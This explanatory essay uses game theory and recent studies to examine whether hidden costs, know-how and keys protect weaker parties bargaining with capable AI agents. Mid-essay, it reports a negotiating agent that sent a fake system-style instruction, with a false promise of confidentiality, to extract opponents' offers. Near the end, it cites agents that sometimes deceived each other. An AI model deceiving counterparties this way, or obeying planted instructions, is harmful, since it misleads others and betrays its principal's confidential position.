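# Can private information preserve human bargaining power against far more capable AI agents?

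## What gives a party bargaining power, and what counts as private information?

In bargaining, parties who would each gain from a deal try to settle its terms. Each prefers some deal to none, but better terms for one leave less for another. The outcome depends partly on what each side knows. A buyer who cannot tell how low a seller would go may pay more than the seller's minimum, and a weak seller may have little to rely on besides the buyer's ignorance.

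AI agents, software systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, now act on one or both sides of such deals. Whether private information still protects people, small firms and small states against them depends on whether it stays hidden, whether hiding it benefits the holder, and whether the stronger party needs it.

### One order and its price

Take a family firm that makes pump seals. A large manufacturer wants to order some, and its AI agent handles the negotiation. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation an agent bargains for. Filling the order would cost the firm $60,000, and the seals are worth $100,000 to the manufacturer. If neither party can make a deal elsewhere, these figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The surplus is the total gain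 from a deal compared with no deal, here $40,000. Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a larger share of the surplus, and it is measured by the share obtained. This usage follows Muthoo (2000), *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) asked what two equally skilled bargainers should expect. He required that they never pass up a deal both would prefer, that removing options they would not have chosen does not change the outcome, and that a symmetrical situation gives a symmetrical result. Only the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains meets these conditions. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60,000 and a buyer will pay no more than $100,000. At a price of $80,000, each gains 20 (in thousands) and the product is 400. At $85,000, the seller gains 25 and the buyer 15, and the product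 drops to 375. When the parties can pay each other in money, the rule gives them equal gains over no deal.

A party's outside option is what it gets if this deal fails. In the Nash split, each side receives its outside option plus half the remaining surplus, so the price is the firm's cost, plus its outside option, plus half that surplus. If another customer would bring the firm a profit of $10,000 on the same machine time, the firm will not sell to the manufacturer below $70,000. The surplus then shrinks to $30,000, and the price rises to $85,000.

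| Firm's outside option | Manufacturer's outside option | Surplus | Price | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $85,000 | $25,000 |
| $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $75,000 | $15,000 |
| $0 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $62,500 | $2,500 |

The firm gets half of the surplus in every row. A better outside option raises its profit by moving the point from which the parties divide the surplus.

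Some outside options only set a floor. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, considers an economist who bargains over pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another, which sets a minimum for her pay. In models where a party chooses when to walk away, an outside offer worth less than what the party would have obtained anyway has no effect, because the threat to take it is not credible. In such a model, the firm's other customer, worth $10,000, would not change the price, since the firm was going to earn $20,000. The Nash split fits better where talks may collapse for reasons neither side controls and both then fall back on what they have.

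Nash explicitly assumed that both parties are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's welfare without consent. When a firm bargains with a far more capable AI agent, skill is no longer equal, and the agent has the advantage. The firm's hope is that the agent does not fully know the firm's preferences, which may work in the firm's favour.

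Suppose the firm's cost is either $60,000 or $75,000, depending on the state of an old machine, and only the firm knows which. The cost is private information, something relevant to the deal that one party knows or controls and the other does not. Economists call the low-cost and high-cost versions of the firm its types, which the other side cannot tell apart. If the manufacturer's agent knew the cost, an equal split would put the price at $80,000 for the low-cost type and $87,500 for the high-cost type. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one collects the extra $7,500. This is an information rent, the gain a party keeps only because the other side does not know its type. The agent has reason to resist paying it and may come to doubt all claims of high costs, including true ones. A firm whose machine really is failing can then lose the order.

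### Costs, know-how and keys

The firm's cost is a fact about the firm itself, like the highest rent a tenant could pay or the date by which a government must have a loan. The other side would use such a fact mainly to set terms. The fact gives its holder no advantage once the other side knows it, and it is hard to keep secret because the holder's offers, refusals and questions all depend on it.

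Know-how and local data are different because they add to the surplus, which gives their holder something to sell besides the seals. Say the firm has found a way of curing rubber that makes its seals last twice as long, or has kept ten years of records on how seals fail in the local water. The manufacturer could make money with either. But once it has the recipe, it can copy the process and need not come back for the next order. The firm's bargaining power therefore depends heavily on whether the knowledge is alienable, meaning that it can be separated from its holder and owned or used by someone else. A written recipe is alienable, while a foreman's feel for a particular press is much less so, at least until somebody records enough of what he does.

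A key is a secret, usually cryptographic, that is needed to use certain data, money or a system. It is normally a long random number with no value apart from what it unlocks. Studying the holder's habits may help a great deal in guessing a cost, but it does not help in guessing a properly random number. The holder can also unlock one file or approve one payment without giving up the key. However, a key cannot stop the other side from finding the same data elsewhere or putting pressure on the holder.

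One negotiation can involve all of these. A hospital that licenses its archive of scans has a lowest acceptable fee, staff who know how the scans were labelled, and a key to the encrypted files. If a buyer guesses the fee, the hospital still has the staff's knowledge and the key.

### What "far more capable" means

An AI agent may have five relevant advantages over a person: it may be better at inferring what is hidden, planning a strategy, committing, waiting, and producing a substitute for what the weaker party holds. An agent may have several of these advantages at once, but they are separate, and each threatens private information in a different way.

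An AI agent can infer private information that nobody disclosed. If the manufacturer's agent works out from old quotes, energy prices and job advertisements that the seals cost $60,000 to make, the firm loses its $7,500. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that the AI system at the shipping company Maersk obtained better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. Inference could explain this, but the system may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the supplier's secrets.

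Planning can overcome a party's private information even if that party never discloses it. An agent might offer a firm a choice between a large order at a low unit price and a small order at a higher one, with terms set so that a low-cost firm does best by choosing the large order. The firm's choice then reveals whether its costs are low. Good planning also takes preparation, which software can repeat without tiring. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, in which entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports a final total of more than 180,000 negotiations. The overall winner, an agent named NegoMate, analysed its role, weighed each issue and fixed its walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.

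Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to an offer or rule. Muthoo explains that a negotiator gains power when backing down would be damaging, as it would be for a government that has promised its voters to concede little in trade talks. If both governments have made such promises, they may fail to agree. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents might condition their behaviour on each other's source code, which would allow forms of commitment that people lack. They add that a principal can choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than a human delegate's, for instance by making it less eager to settle. If the manufacturer's agent can show that $65,000 is its final offer, the low-cost firm does best to accept, and claiming a higher cost no longer helps it.

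Patience also gives a party bargaining power. In Muthoo's example of a house sale, the seller would accept as little as £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000. If both are equally impatient, they are likely to settle at £60,000, but a buyer who desperately needs a house may pay £69,000 to an owner in no hurry. Delay can also reveal private information, because a party that holds out through a strike or a stalled negotiation gives credible evidence that its position is as strong as it claims. An opponent that loses little by waiting can hold off agreeing until it has seen that evidence. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents can persist through repeated failures and monitor a task for longer, at a much lower cost than people. But the principal an agent represents may still be unable to wait. A manufacturer whose assembly line has stopped for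 lack of seals loses money every day, however long its agent can keep negotiating.

Even if the firm guards its costs, recipe and keys perfectly, secrecy can't preserve its bargaining power once the agent can produce a substitute. If the agent designs a process that lets the manufacturer make equivalent seals for $65,000, the manufacturer's outside option becomes $35,000 and the firm's profit falls to $2,500, as in the last row of the table. If the manufacturer can make them for less than $60,000, there is no surplus left to share.

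### Where AI agents already bargain

*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) calls a market agentic when buyers and sellers leave the searching, the talking and sometimes the purchase itself to AI agents. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan. Revilla and Saenz describe how Walmart's software agrees replenishment terms for some low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a person approves the final agreement. *PieArena* (2026), a large negotiation benchmark, found MBA-level performance among the leading language agents in February 2026, and newer models have come out since.

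Small parties mostly face these systems as counterparties, but some now have agents of their own. Overdrive's *Hey Bubba, why hasn't AI taken over trucking?* (2026) describes a voice agent for truckers who own their vehicles. The trucker names a route and a price floor, and the agent phones and emails ten or more freight brokers at the same time, using each offer to seek a better one from the others. The floor is a reservation price, and the parallel calls create outside options. This description comes from the product's founder, and the rates that truckers get with it would be a better test. Consumers have shopping agents too. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some online retailers accept them and others, including Amazon, block them.

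Having one's own AI agent narrows the gap in ability. Shahidi and colleagues expect it to give someone who buys a house once a decade roughly the negotiating power of a frequent trader. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested the idea in a simulated car-rental market where language models played both renters and sellers. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel a pre-ticked extra charge. When sellers' terms were fixed, these renters saved $13.7 per day. When sellers could adjust rates and fees, the saving fell to $8.7, of which $3.7 came from getting a car instead of paying for taxis. Renters without an assistant paid about the same as before.

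Two features of the design limit how far this result generalizes. The sellers could not see who had an assistant, so that fact was private information and they had to offer everybody the same terms. The assistants and the sellers also ran on models of similar size, which leaves open what happens when one side's agent is far stronger.

An agent also needs to know something about its principal to help, so private information can leak from the agent as well as from the principal. Bisaha (2026) reports in *AI agents can save you money* that people must give up more privacy to technology companies to get the most out of such agents. The other side in a negotiation may also extract the information from the agent. One successful entrant in the negotiation competition sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to best and final,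 and assured them that it would not see the answers.

An agent can leak private information without being tricked. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a buyer's agent shop for headphones on behalf of consumers whose maximum price ranged from $50 to $500. In one version, the agent received only a description of the person, such as a consultant who takes long flights, and not their maximum price. A separate model then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Its estimates rose by $1.00 for every $1 increase in the true maximum. They still rose by $0.93 after the researchers removed every detail about the person from the transcript, so the manner of shopping revealed what the buyer would pay.

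The researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest particular price levels, so real customers' price levels may be harder to infer. When the agent received a dollar budget and instructions to keep it confidential, the estimates rose by only $0.21 for each additional dollar of budget. That agent had less to reveal, but it also had no information about long flights, so it asked general questions about features and warranties.

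## How does hidden information earn its holder a share, and what does it cost?

Hiding what a deal is worth to you helps only if the other side offers better terms because it doesn't know. Suppose a good is worth 10 to a buyer with probability 0.3 and 4 otherwise, and only the buyer knows which. The seller has no costs and names one price, which the buyer can take or leave. At a price of 4, both types buy and the seller earns 4. At a price of 10, only the high-value type buys, so the seller earns 3 on average. Any price in between also loses the low-value type and earns less than 3 on average. The seller therefore charges 4, and a high-value buyer keeps 6. The buyer's expected gain from private information, called the information rent, is 0.3 times 6, or 1.8, which is 31% of the expected surplus of 5.8. A seller who knew the buyer's value would charge that amount and leave the buyer nothing.

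If the chance of a high value is 0.6, the seller earns 6 on average by charging 10 and only 4 by charging 4, so the seller charges 10. A high-value buyer now pays all that the good is worth to them, and a low-value buyer goes without, which wastes an expected 1.6 of the 7.6 in value that trade could create. The buyer's value is as well hidden as before, but the buyer no longer gains anything from hiding it.

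The two prices earn the seller the same amount when the chance is 0.4. The buyer's expected rent rises to 2.4 as the chance approaches 0.4, then drops to zero above it. So a seller can eliminate the rent without identifying the buyer's type. A noisy inference that raises its estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 is enough. These figures also assume the seller sticks to its price. If buyers expect a lower offer after a refusal, the seller may have to start lower.

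The pump-seal firm, with its hidden cost of $60,000 or $75,000, is in the same position on the selling side. Suppose the manufacturer's agent makes a single final offer for the seals, which are worth $100,000 to the manufacturer. Both types of firm would accept $75,000, which leaves the manufacturer $25,000. Only the low-cost firm would accept $60,000, which leaves the manufacturer $40,000. If the agent puts the chance of a low cost above 62.5%, it does better by offering $60,000. A low-cost firm then earns nothing, and a high-cost firm loses an order that would have created $25,000 of surplus. If the agent thinks a low cost is less likely than that, it offers $75,000, and a low-cost firm earns a rent of $15,000.

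### Where the rent comes from

A seller who tries to avoid the rent by offering a menu earns no more than with the best single price. The menu could offer the good outright at a high price and, for less money, a lottery ticket that delivers the good with probability x. A low-value buyer will pay up to 4x for the ticket. At that price, a high-value buyer would gain 6x from the ticket, so the seller can charge at most 10 − 6x for the good outright. With a 0.3 chance of a high value, this menu earns 3 + x on average, which is highest when x is 1 and everybody pays 4 for the good. With a 0.6 chance, it earns 6 − 2x, which is highest when the seller offers no ticket.

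Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, derive the general rule. A mechanism is a fixed set of rules that turns the parties' messages into a trade and a payment, and it is truthful if each type does best by reporting its value honestly when the others do. Take a buyer with value v and a type with a slightly lower value t. By claiming to be the lower type, the buyer would get what that type gets, plus an extra v − t whenever the claim led to a trade. Honesty must therefore leave the buyer better off than the lower type by at least that much. The lower type must not gain by claiming v either, which limits the difference from above. Adding up these small steps from the lowest possible value, v₀, gives

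U(v) = U(v₀) + ∫ p(t) dt, with the integral running from v₀ to v.

Here U is a type's expected gain and p(t) is the probability that type t trades. Payments do not appear in the integral, so rules that determine who trades and what the lowest type gets also determine everyone's rent. At a price of 4, any buyer with a value between 4 and 10 would trade for certain, so the high-value type gains 6 × 1. At a price of 10, no buyer with a value below 10 would trade, and the high-value type gains nothing. A high-value buyer's rent therefore comes from the seller's willingness to sell to people who value the good less.

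The formula also covers haggling, because of the revelation principle. In an equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, no party would gain by changing its strategy alone. A mediator could instead ask each party for its value in confidence and play that party's own strategy on its behalf. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, its strategy would not have been its best one in the original haggling. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it leads to the same outcomes as the haggling. This gives some protection to a party facing a far more capable agent. The agent can reduce the party's rent only by trading less often with weaker types or by giving the weakest type less, but this limit holds only if the agent does not learn the party's type and the party responds sensibly.

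In a standard benchmark, the buyer's private value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At a price p, the seller makes a sale with probability 1 − p and so expects to earn p(1 − p). The best price is 1/2, which earns the seller 1/4 on average. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then gains 0.3, the width of the range of lower values at which buyers would also buy. Averaged over all values, private information earns the buyer 1/8, a quarter of the possible surplus of 1/2. Another quarter is lost because buyers with values below 1/2 do not buy.

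### Knowing less, and being partly known

A buyer can sometimes get a better price by not knowing exactly what a good is worth to it. In the earlier case, the chance of a high value was 0.6 and an informed buyer earned nothing. Suppose the buyer instead has only an imperfect test. When the value is high, the test confirms it five times out of six, and in all other cases it shows nothing. The buyer then learns half the time that the good is worth 10, and otherwise knows only that it is worth 5.2 on average. The seller knows how the test works but does not see the result. A price of 10 would sell half the time and earn 5 on average, while a price of 5.2 would always sell. The seller therefore charges 5.2, and the buyer's expected gain rises from 0 to 2.4.

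*Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) derives the test of this kind that is best for the buyer. It spreads the buyer's estimates so that every price in a certain range earns the seller the same amount, and the seller charges the lowest. In the paper's example, with values uniform on 0 to 1, that price is about 0.2037. The chance that the buyer's estimate reaches a price s is 0.2037/s, up to a top estimate of about 0.87. The seller would therefore make a sale 51% of the time at a price of 0.4 and 25% of the time at 0.8, earning 0.2037 on average at either price. The price cannot fall further because the estimates would then have to vary more than the true values allow. The buyer always buys, sometimes at a loss, and expects to gain about 0.3, compared with 0.125 under full knowledge. The seller's profit falls from 0.25 to about 0.2. In the two-value example,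 the same design would lower the price to 4 and raise the buyer's gain to 3.6.

The gain depends on the seller seeing how much the buyer has learned before setting the price. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) studies a buyer who learns in private at a small cost. If the seller charged 0.2, the buyer would buy regardless of the test result, so would have no reason to pay for the test. The price has to be one at which the information is worth having. As the cost of learning approaches zero, the price in the uniform example tends to about 0.715, and the buyer's gain falls to just over 0.04. The buyer's estimates have the same distribution as before, but the gain is less than a seventh as large, and more than half of the possible surplus is lost. A buyer who can learn privately at a small cost can therefore end up much worse off than one who already has the information,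 or one who the seller can see lacks some of it.

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) studies the opposite case, in which the buyer knows its value perfectly and the seller learns something about it. The seller never earns less than it would from the best single price, since it can ignore what it has learned, and the buyer never gets less than zero, since it can refuse to buy. Their combined gains cannot exceed the total surplus. The paper proves that every outcome within these limits is possible, depending on what the seller learns.

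The two-value example shows how partial exposure can help buyers. Of 150 buyers, 90 value the good at 10 and 60 value it at 4, so the chance of a high value is again 0.6. Someone sorts them into a group of 100, with all 60 low-value buyers and 40 high-value buyers, and a group of the other 50 high-value buyers. The seller sees only which group a buyer is in. In the larger group, prices of 4 and 10 both earn 400, so the seller is willing to charge 4. In the smaller group, it charges 10 and earns 500. The seller makes 900 in total, the same as if it had charged everyone 10, but now every buyer gets the good and the 40 high-value buyers in the larger group gain 6 each, an average gain of 1.6 across all 150 buyers.

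| What the parties know (0.6 chance of a high value) | Price | Seller | Buyer | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the value, seller does not | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both know the value | 10 or 4 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither knows the value | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer has the imperfect test | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Buyer knows the value, seller sees the group | 4 or 10 | 6 | 1.6 | 0 |

When the chance of a high value is only 0.3, by contrast, the buyer already gets everything above the seller's minimum of 4, so anything more the seller learns cannot help the buyer and may hurt them. With uniform values, what the seller learns could double the buyer's gain from 1/8 to 1/4 or reduce it to zero.

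Much therefore depends on who sorts the buyers. A seller's own agent would sort them as finely as it could and take the entire surplus. The grouping that favours buyers needs an intermediary that has the data and wants buyers to gain. Even then, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) observe in an earlier version of the paper that buyers with the same value end up in different groups at different prices, so each would still want to misreport its value to the intermediary. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a side claim that random prices within a group can always be replaced by fixed prices in suitably drawn groups, and repaired it with a new definition. The result about the division of surplus does not rest on that claim. Buyers face a greater problem when the seller can also vary quality. *Screening and Segmenting*, by Heumann, Bergemann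 and Wang, identifies when every division of the market into segments harms consumers.

### Why good deals fail

When both sides have secrets, the gains they must receive to reveal them honestly can add up to more than the trade creates. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value, where the two figures are independent, each can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap. They proved that no mechanism can produce a trade every time the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost while also meeting three conditions: honesty is each side's best policy if the other is honest, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money.

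The rent formula shows why. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are both uniform on 0 to 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, a buyer with value t would trade with probability t, the chance that the cost is lower. Integrating that probability from 0 to v shows that a buyer with value v must gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same reasoning, the seller must average at least 1/6. Together they would need at least 1/3, but the whole surplus averages only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply at least another 1/6.

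Without a subsidy, the best the buyer and seller can do is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. That yields an expected gain of 9/64, or 84% of the possible 1/6. Seven of every sixteen worthwhile deals fail, though these are the ones with the smallest gains. The parties can reach this result in a simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which both name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. With a cost of 0.40 and a value of 0.60, the seller asks for 0.517 and the buyer offers 0.483, so they don't trade. They lose a joint gain of 0.20 because each held out for a better price.

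The theorem does not apply to all hidden information. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's own counterexample, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, they trade only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, which is the only trade worth making. A fixed price also works if the lowest possible value is above the highest possible cost. This was the case in the simulated markets of *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), where AI bargainers closed at least 97.5% of deals. A fixed price would work for the pump-seal order too, since $75,000 would suit both types of firm. If that order fails, it is because the manufacturer's agent gambled on $60,000 instead.

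States take the same gamble in a crisis. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that war hurts both sides, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and state A would lose 20 by fighting. State B would lose 10 if it is resolute and 30 if it is reluctant, and only B knows which it is. War is then worth 30 to A, 40 to a resolute B and 20 to a reluctant B. A can safely take 60 of the territory, or it can take 80, which only a reluctant B would accept. If A thinks there is a 0.8 chance that B is reluctant, taking 80 gives it 70 on average, so it accepts a one-in-five risk of war to gain an extra 10.

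B also cannot solve the problem by announcing that it will fight, because a reluctant B would announce the same thing if this made A take less. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, and answers that states have reason to misrepresent their resolve. A signal carries information only if a less resolute state would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it can also raise the risk of war. A state may even hide its strength, because revealing it would expose a vulnerability or spoil a surprise attack. Secrecy can therefore endanger a weak state that is determined to resist, because its opponent demands too much when it cannot tell this state from one that would give in.

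Used-car auctions show how large such losses can be. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) studied about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale auctions, where dealers, rental companies and banks sell used cars to other dealers. When the highest bid falls short of the seller's secret minimum, the seller and the highest bidder exchange offers. Larsen used the bidding to estimate what the cars were worth to buyers, and sellers' replies to the first offer to put bounds on what the cars were worth to sellers. About 35% of the negotiations failed. In 17–24% of all negotiations, there was no sale even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These missed sales lost 12–23% of the available gains from trade.

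Secrecy alone explains little of this loss. Larsen calculated that the best mechanism compatible with both sides' secrets would fall short of perfect trade by only $9–59. Actual bargaining fell short of that mechanism by $377–1,123 for cars sold by dealers and by $223–834 for those sold by large fleet and leasing companies. Exchanging offers back and forth may be inefficient, or traders may have settled into wasteful bluffing and holding out. The best mechanism may also be unrealistic, since it assumes that everyone knows how values are distributed and can follow complicated rules. Still, the estimates suggest that much of the waste comes from how people bargain, and that better procedures could recover some of it without requiring anyone to reveal their secrets. AI agents have not eliminated this waste so far. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), simulated supply negotiations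 where only the buyer knew the demand reached agreement in 98.9% of cases but lost 21–34% of the surplus through delay.

### Could the parties prove what they know?

Letting people prove what they know can prevent breakdowns caused by hidden information. In the two-value example with a 0.6 chance of a high value, a low-value buyer who could prove its value would get the good for 4 instead of going without. The seller would collect all of the recovered 1.6, because the buyer would pay exactly what the good is worth to it.

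The ability to prove one's value can also eliminate the rent from hiding it. When the chance of a high value is 0.3, both types pay 4, so a low-value buyer neither gains nor loses by showing evidence of its value. But if sellers expect low-value buyers to show evidence, they will take silence as a sign of a high value and charge 10. The expected rent of 1.8 then disappears, even though no high-value buyer has disclosed anything. Economists call this unravelling. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines a broad class of such situations, in which a party would rather keep the other side uninformed. It finds that voluntary disclosure can give this party practically any payoff that an intermediary choosing what to reveal could have arranged for it. In some equilibria, however, the party ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

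Some parties will refuse to disclose information even to prevent a disaster. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with an army that may be weak or strong and a vulnerable point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also discover the vulnerable point, so the strong country keeps them out. If the rival thinks the army is unlikely enough to be strong, it offers too little territory for the strong country to accept, and the two go to war.

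DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each party hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other party's device. If each device finds that the other will disclose its party's information and carry out the agreed deal, both do so. Otherwise, a device reveals nothing to the other party and punishes that party. The strong country could then admit inspectors only if the rival had bound itself to leave the vulnerable point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure while being punished, including outcomes in which no worthwhile deal fails. They also give a program that approximately implements this without requiring the parties to run identical code.

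Conditional disclosure can preserve the surplus despite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem because the devices verify each party's type, so nobody has to pay for honesty. But an information rent is a payment for honesty, and without it an efficient deal can leave the buyer with nearly all of the surplus or almost none. How the parties divide it then depends on whatever other bargaining power they have.

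Two agents might also insist on different efficient deals and end up with no deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that research on programs that read each other has focused on which equilibria exist and paid less attention to what happens when the parties fail to settle on the same one. DiGiovanni and Clifton also acknowledge this difficulty.

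DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme would be hard to put into practice. In 2023, they wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that it needs. A program's code may also expose the private information before the other side has disclosed anything. To prevent this, they suggest having copies of both agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that erases its contents if a copy tries to pass on forbidden information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical, and that differently built agents may have incompatible ways of committing themselves. Reading code also does not guarantee good conduct. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents that could inspect each other's programs sometimes cooperated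 and sometimes deceived.

These obstacles are greatest for the less capable side. A family firm that negotiates in person has no source code to show. If it does use an agent, the firm must still make sure that the program the manufacturer discloses will actually make the manufacturer's decisions, and that the firm has understood what the program does. If the firm is wrong about either, it has revealed its cost figures without getting a binding commitment in return.

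## Does a stronger party that can commit and wait take the advantage away?

In the example where the good is worth 10 to the buyer with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, the seller charges 10 and the buyer gains nothing from keeping the value secret. This holds only if the seller sticks to that price. If only a low-value buyer would refuse 10, a refusal shows that the buyer values the good at 4, and the seller would then like to charge 4. A high-value buyer who foresees this will also refuse 10 and wait for the lower price.

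In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase conjectured that this temptation destroys a monopolist's power. If the good lasts and the seller can cut its price quickly, the price should fall almost at once to the lowest level the seller could ever want to charge.

### Why a seller that keeps making offers earns less

A party's discount factor measures its patience. With a factor of 0.9, a gain one round from now is worth 90% of the same gain today. Suppose buyer and seller share this factor and the seller makes one offer per round. The last price will be 4, since both types accept it and the seller has no reason to go lower. One round earlier, a high-value buyer can wait for a gain of 6, which is worth 5.4 now, so they will pay at most 4.6. The seller therefore opens at 4.6, which a high-value buyer accepts, and cuts the price to 4 if the buyer refuses, for an expected payoff of 4.2.

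The seller could lower the price more slowly, from 5.14 to 4.6 to 4. But if a high-value buyer always accepted 5.14, the seller would take a refusal as proof of a low value and drop the price straight to 4, which would make refusing worthwhile. A high-value buyer therefore accepts 5.14 only some of the time, and the seller expects to earn just 4.11.

| Discount factor | Opening price | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost |
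|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with the seller committed to one price | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 4.06 | 4.02 | 3.56 | 0.02 |
| Close to 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |

Rapid offers push the discount factor towards 1 because little value is lost between offers. An AI agent that can revise its price every second, and cannot stop itself from doing so, is therefore in a worse position than a shopkeeper who can change prices only once a year.

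A seller who can cut prices quickly still can't run down the whole range and charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, because buyers know that the low price is only moments away. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, discuss this strategy using the example of a mineral water supplier who stands at the spring and changes the price at will. Their proof, published the following year, covers many buyers with different values, and they show that one buyer with a hidden value presents essentially the same problem.

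*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) computes how much a seller loses when it can't commit to a price. The seller can make 200 offers, the discount factor is 0.99, and buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The seller opens at 0.115 and earns 0.058, less than a quarter of the 0.25 it would earn with commitment.

### When the price does not fall

The most important condition is that the buyer's lowest possible value exceeds the seller's cost. The seller then knows it can always make a profitable final sale, and trade ends after a limited number of offers. If some buyers value the good at no more than it costs, there is no natural last price, and Gul and colleagues found a range of equilibria. Prices still collapse in those where buyers respond only to the current offer, but in some others the seller keeps its profit.

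The Coase conjecture also requires that the seller be able to serve everyone quickly. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) shows that even a tiny cost of building capacity lets the seller keep at least 29.8% of the monopoly profit. A seller with little capacity cannot quickly sell to all the remaining buyers at a low price, so buyers have less reason to wait.

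An outside option can hurt the buyer here. Suppose that either type of buyer can leave for good at any time and take a substitute worth 1. The seller will never charge less than 3, so a low-value buyer gains nothing by waiting and leaves at once. Any buyer who stays after refusing an offer must have a high value, so the seller has no reason to charge less than 9. The buyer ends up with 1 on average, compared with almost 3.6 without the outside option. The economists Simon Board and Marek Pycia proposed this explanation for prices that stay high.

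E-books offer a test, since they last, cost almost nothing to copy and can change price at any time. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) describes a study that used the prices of public-domain e-books as a proxy for marginal cost. Other e-books started well above that level and kept selling over many periods, and their prices did not fall steadily. To explain this, one of its authors thinks that firms manage to commit to a price, while the other favours Board and Pycia's model. Under either explanation, a buyer should not count on a seller giving in and lowering the price.

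A seller may not need commitment if it has many goods to sell. Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, considers a buyer whose values for different goods are independent. With 100 goods, each worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, the total will usually be within about 30 of 760. The seller does not know which goods the buyer likes, but it can offer the whole bundle for a little less than the likely total. Whitmeyer proves that as the number of goods grows, the seller's revenue approaches the full 7.6 per good, provided that waiting a round for so many goods remains costly. If offers come fast enough, the buyer again keeps about 3.6 per good. This gives a small supplier a reason to negotiate separately over each product. The argument is weaker when values move together, for example because one hidden fact, such as an ageing machine, affects every product.

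### Contracts that run themselves

A smart contract is a program that carries out a deal without further consent from the parties. A seller who could never change the program would set the price at 10 and earn 6. In practice, the issuer often keeps a way to switch the program off. Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023) prove in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* that a contract helps even a seller who can replace it in any round.

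In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.99, their contract has the buyer privately report the good's value to the program. If the buyer reports 10, the program sells immediately with probability 0.87, at a price of 4.46. If the buyer reports 4, it doesn't sell in the first round. In each later round, if the good is still unsold, the program sells it with a probability of about 4%, at a price equal to the reported value. A high-value buyer who reported 4 would have to wait to buy at that price, for an expected gain of 4.8 after discounting. Reporting 10 gives the same expected gain, so the buyer has no reason to lie.

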